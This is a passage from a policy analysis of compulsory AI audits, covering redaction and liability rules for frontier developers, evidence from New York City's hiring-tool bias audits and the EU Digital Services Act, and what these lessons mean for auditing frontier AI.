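The next year's auditor could check the redactions, because the audit covers the section of the Act that contains the redaction rules, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of whatever Northmoor has published. But Northmoor would choose that auditor and redact the auditor's report too. An employee who works on safety incidents could also report an improper redaction to the attorney general, and the Act would protect them from retaliation.

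The July FRONTIER Act would give officials more control. The Commerce Department could see the full text of an IVO's report and the supporting materials on request. If the department, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the department would have 30 days to review it. Overbroad redactions could lead to the same daily fines as other violations of the publication rules. But journalists and researchers could not ask for a review, and the bill would exempt the reports from federal freedom-of-information requests.

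The bill would also let a developer hide its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover most of what readers want to know about safeguards. A department friendly to the industry might accept that broad reading, and nobody outside government could use the full text to challenge it.

Auditors could help here with little extra work, since they already know what was redacted. A law could have the auditor write the public summary and state whether it agreed with each redaction. Officials would still need the unredacted report to settle disagreements, but readers would at least know that a disagreement existed.

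### Whether passing should protect a developer from lawsuits

The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved body had certified their models. The final law only makes an audit relevant to a developer's liability. The bills that Fathom has promoted in other states would give developers some protection. Illinois law gives them none, and neither would the July FRONTIER Act, although that bill would protect the independent verification organisations (IVOs).

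Supporters argue that legal protection encourages companies to take part. A developer that commissions a voluntary audit may be paying for a document that its opponents can use in court. If the auditor warns Northmoor about a weak safeguard and somebody is hurt before the company repairs it, the warning makes a negligence claim easier to win. Northmoor's lawyers might therefore advise against an audit. Legal protection offsets that risk and gives a careful company some assurance that a jury will not later apply a standard nobody had mentioned.

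Opponents reply that a certificate can protect a company from liability for conduct that no auditor examined. If passing a compliance audit were a defence, the victims of an attack planned with Northmoor's model might lose their case because the company had asked its 100 textbook questions. A certificate issued in January might also protect a company that changed its model in June.

American law on medical products shows how much this choice can matter. In 2008 the Supreme Court largely protected makers of the riskiest medical devices from state injury claims if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. A year later it let a patient sue a drug maker over a warning label the agency had approved. The agency had scrutinized both products far more closely than a compliance audit would, so it would be odd to give an AI developer stronger protection for keeping promises it wrote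 itself.

The argument about participation is also much weaker once audits are compulsory, because developers no longer need a reward for having one. The remaining worry is that staff may be less candid with an auditor if anything they admit could appear in a lawsuit.

Reducing penalties for companies that fix problems promptly would address that worry better than immunity. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and generally correct it within 60, among other conditions. The waiver excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, and injured people can still sue. An AI law could adapt this policy by reducing Northmoor's fine if the company disclosed the missed test before the auditor found it and tested the released model straight away.

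## What compulsory audits of algorithms have achieved in New York City and the European Union

No frontier developer has yet been through a compulsory audit, so the best evidence on how companies respond to one comes from two laws on narrower subjects. Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's law required its largest online platforms and search engines to complete their first audits by the summer of 2024.

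### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts applicants for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

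The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, though not proof of it.

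Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and go on using the tool. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can miss bias in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The two rates are equal, so their ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of women and 15% of men get an interview, a ratio of about 0.33.

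### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, looking for audits and notices as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

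The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only one might need an audit. A company without a report may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

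The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The results that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

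An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to keep it quiet. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), and a discrimination case could cost far more. The threat of a federal case has since weakened, because in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

### What the published audits left out

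Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

This seems inconsistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 because the two studies counted different things. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of all reports would contain at least one such ratio. In practice, the ratios in a report are not independent, and the second study covered more reports. Even so, quite a few employers evidently published unflattering figures, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the missing reports.

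A larger problem is that auditors often didn't know the applicants' sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants do not state their sex. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's leaves out those 40. The table shows how much including them could change the ratio if the men's rate stayed at 50%.

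| Assumption about the 40 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45% | 0.90 |
| Half are women, none of whom advanced | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All are women, none of whom advanced | 32% | 0.64 |
| All are women, all of whom advanced | 61% | 1.21 |

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it puts all the missing applicants in one group. If the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

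An employer can also publish an audit that contains little or no data on its own applicants, because the rules allow auditors to pool data from several users of the same tool. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on the tool, so they will usually show little bias even if the tool is biased.

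Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. The rules compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors seem likely to disagree much more about whether a frontier developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, which Illinois will ask them to decide.

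Some auditors gave verdicts as well as figures. One firm said that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

The city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. The employer that hires the auditor often can't provide what the auditor needs, because most employers rent their tools from software companies that hold the training data and control how the tool works. Local Law 144 places no duties on those companies. The auditors in Groves and colleagues' study reported serious difficulty getting data, and the study concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Illinois should largely avoid this access problem, because its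 audit duty falls on the developer that built the model and holds the records.

The published audits are also hard to track from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 update for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. New York has no central archive, and employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

### Enforcement by complaint

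The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that it got no new resources to make up for this when the law passed, and that it had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. An applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether the law covers that software. Applicants who wanted to complain could have trouble reaching the right office. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, had staff make test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

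The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. The department had not used its formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city technology experts available to it.

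All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the department checked companies that had at least tried to comply. If inspectors examine only published reports, an employer can reduce its risk of review by not publishing one.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix its handling of complaints and to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller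 had found.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and the firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspectors should help with missing and faulty audits, but they will still have to determine, for each employer, how much weight a manager gave to a score.

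### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and the risks their designs create. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The European Commission formally designates each service that needs an audit and publishes the list, so the EU has no equivalent of null compliance. A platform may dispute its designation in court, but it can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

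Auditors also have stronger rights than in New York or Illinois. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and to its premises, must answer their oral and written questions, and must not try to influence the result. The platform still chooses the auditor, but an auditor may not work for a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related services in the year before the audit.

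The auditor must reach its conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), a term from financial auditing. Under the Commission's draft rules, auditors had to consider three risks (*Addressing the regulatory gap*, 2024). Inherent risk is the chance that the platform's activities would lead to a breach if it had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the platform's controls miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses the breach. Financial auditors often multiply these three risks together.

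For example, if there is a 40% chance of a breach, a 25% chance that the company's controls miss it and a 10% chance that the auditor then misses it too, the overall risk of an undetected breach is 1%. If the company's controls missed 80% of breaches, the auditor could miss only about 3% of the remainder to keep the overall risk at 1%. Accountants can base such estimates on long experience, but nobody has a comparable record for the systems that recommend videos to teenagers.

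The auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The Commission's detailed rules require a separate conclusion on each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that broke one rule out of 80 therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that broke 30, so the conclusions on individual obligations are a better basis for comparing platforms.

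### The accounting firms and their criteria

Large accounting firms carried out much of the first round of audits. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of some of the audit reports. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also cites EY's audits of Google Search, YouTube, three other Google services, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. In total, EY audited at least ten of the first 19 designated services.

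These firms can send large teams to a platform and already have procedures for gathering evidence. When one firm audits several platforms, it can also compare them. But if EY's usual method can't detect a certain kind of failure, EY may miss it on ten services at once. In New York, by contrast, specialists dominate. Gerchick and colleagues found that three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports.

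Auditors can disagree about what the Digital Services Act requires because some of its duties are much vaguer than others. A platform must offer at least one version of its recommendations that does not use a profile of the user. Even for this seemingly simple duty, one auditor might check that the setting exists and read the design documents, while another might create test accounts and watch whether the recommendations still follow each account's viewing history. The second method could reveal a setting that doesn't work.

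The duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections, is much harder to audit because the Act requires a platform's measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" without specifying how effective. Suppose a video platform adds a reminder for teenagers to take a break after an hour. One auditor might carry out something close to a compliance audit and be satisfied that the company studied the risk, chose a measure and introduced it. Another auditor, applying the same article, might carry out something closer to an adequacy assessment and ask whether teenagers watched less.

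### Whether findings led to action

A platform that gets anything less than a positive audit opinion has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises this as a duty to take the measures needed to carry out the recommendations, but the Act itself lets a platform reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. This is stricter than the rule in Illinois, where a developer can ignore its auditor's advice without explanation. The Commission receives the full audit report, while the public gets a version from which the platform may remove confidential material.

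The most visible enforcement, however, began without an audit. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It had opened the case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before platforms published the first audits. The Commission's own staff had found the problems without audit reports, though the reports may have supplied evidence later.

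It is harder to tell how much the audits changed the platforms' behaviour. A platform that improves its complaints form after EY recommends it may be responding to the recommendation, to an open investigation, or to the threat of a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Nobody assigned platforms to audits at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories, and every designated platform became subject to the audit duty and the other strict rules at the same time.

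### ChatGPT's first compulsory audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), there are 28 designated services in total, and the new ones must comply by January 2027.

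If ChatGPT follows the same timetable as the first platforms, its first audit will be due by about January 2028 and public by about April. OpenAI would have to give an outside auditor access to some of its records during 2027, before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

That auditor will examine ChatGPT as a service to the public. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) lists removing illegal content among OpenAI's new duties. OpenAI must also assess systemic risks, including effects on public health and public security, so the auditor might well ask how the company stops ChatGPT from helping someone make a pathogen. But the Act gives the auditor little reason to examine a model that OpenAI uses only in-house, or how well the company protects its model weights. Rules written for lists of search results will not always fit a conversation, and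 Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

### The case for the two laws

Defenders of these laws can point to an auditing profession and a public record that barely existed before. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, draws on financial auditing to develop criteria for auditing hiring tools under Local Law 144. Another audit firm, Eticas, studied published audits and built software to automate the required tests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of Eticas then listed the law's weaknesses, including its treatment of demographic groups and unreliable data, to help other cities and states. Eticas sells the software, but its list is still useful to legislators. Holistic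 AI, which began with hiring tools, later audited Wikipedia under the Digital Services Act.

The published audits also revealed their own faults. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because New York's rules require auditors to state how many applicants they left out. Before 2023, an employer could rely on a tool with the same gaps without publishing any figures for outsiders to criticise.

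Some employers changed their behaviour even though the city was doing little to enforce the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had begun to avoid automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Avoiding the tools may or may not help applicants. If a company replaces a tool that has an impact ratio of 0.75 with recruiters whose ratio is 0.65, discrimination gets worse, and nobody will notice, because the law doesn't require the recruiters to be audited.

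These benefits go mostly to auditors, researchers and future legislators. Local Law 144 was meant to reduce discrimination in hiring, but Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether it has.

### Lessons for audits of frontier developers

Null compliance should be less of a problem for frontier audits than for New York's hiring audits, because only a handful of developers are likely to be covered and the attorney general can ask each of them. No city agency could do that with every employer in New York. The Illinois thresholds are still hard for outsiders to check. Revenue and computing are more objective than the weight a manager gives to a score, but developers often keep their computing totals secret. If a company near the threshold publishes no audit, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt because it trained its model with 9 × 10^25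 operations. A public list of covered developers, like the Commission's, would resolve that uncertainty.

Illinois also avoids some of New York's problems with records because the state receives a copy of each report. A new audit should therefore not erase the record of the old one, and officials could put the copies in one public archive at little cost.

New York's experience with enforcement is more worrying for Illinois. The city gave a technical law to an agency without the staff or expertise to enforce it, and the agency missed most of the problems in reports that were already public. Illinois officials will have far fewer reports to read, but each will be much harder to judge than a table of selection rates. Bullock already doubts the state's capacity. The attorney general will need at least a few people who can recognise a weak audit.

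The two laws offer much less guidance on catastrophic risk. A hiring tool may process thousands of applicants a year, so an auditor with good data can measure its bias and check whether next year's version is better. An auditor of frontier AI has no comparable count of catastrophes. Suppose audits halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of a decade without one would be about 98% without the audits and 99% with them, so such a decade would be little evidence that the audits worked.
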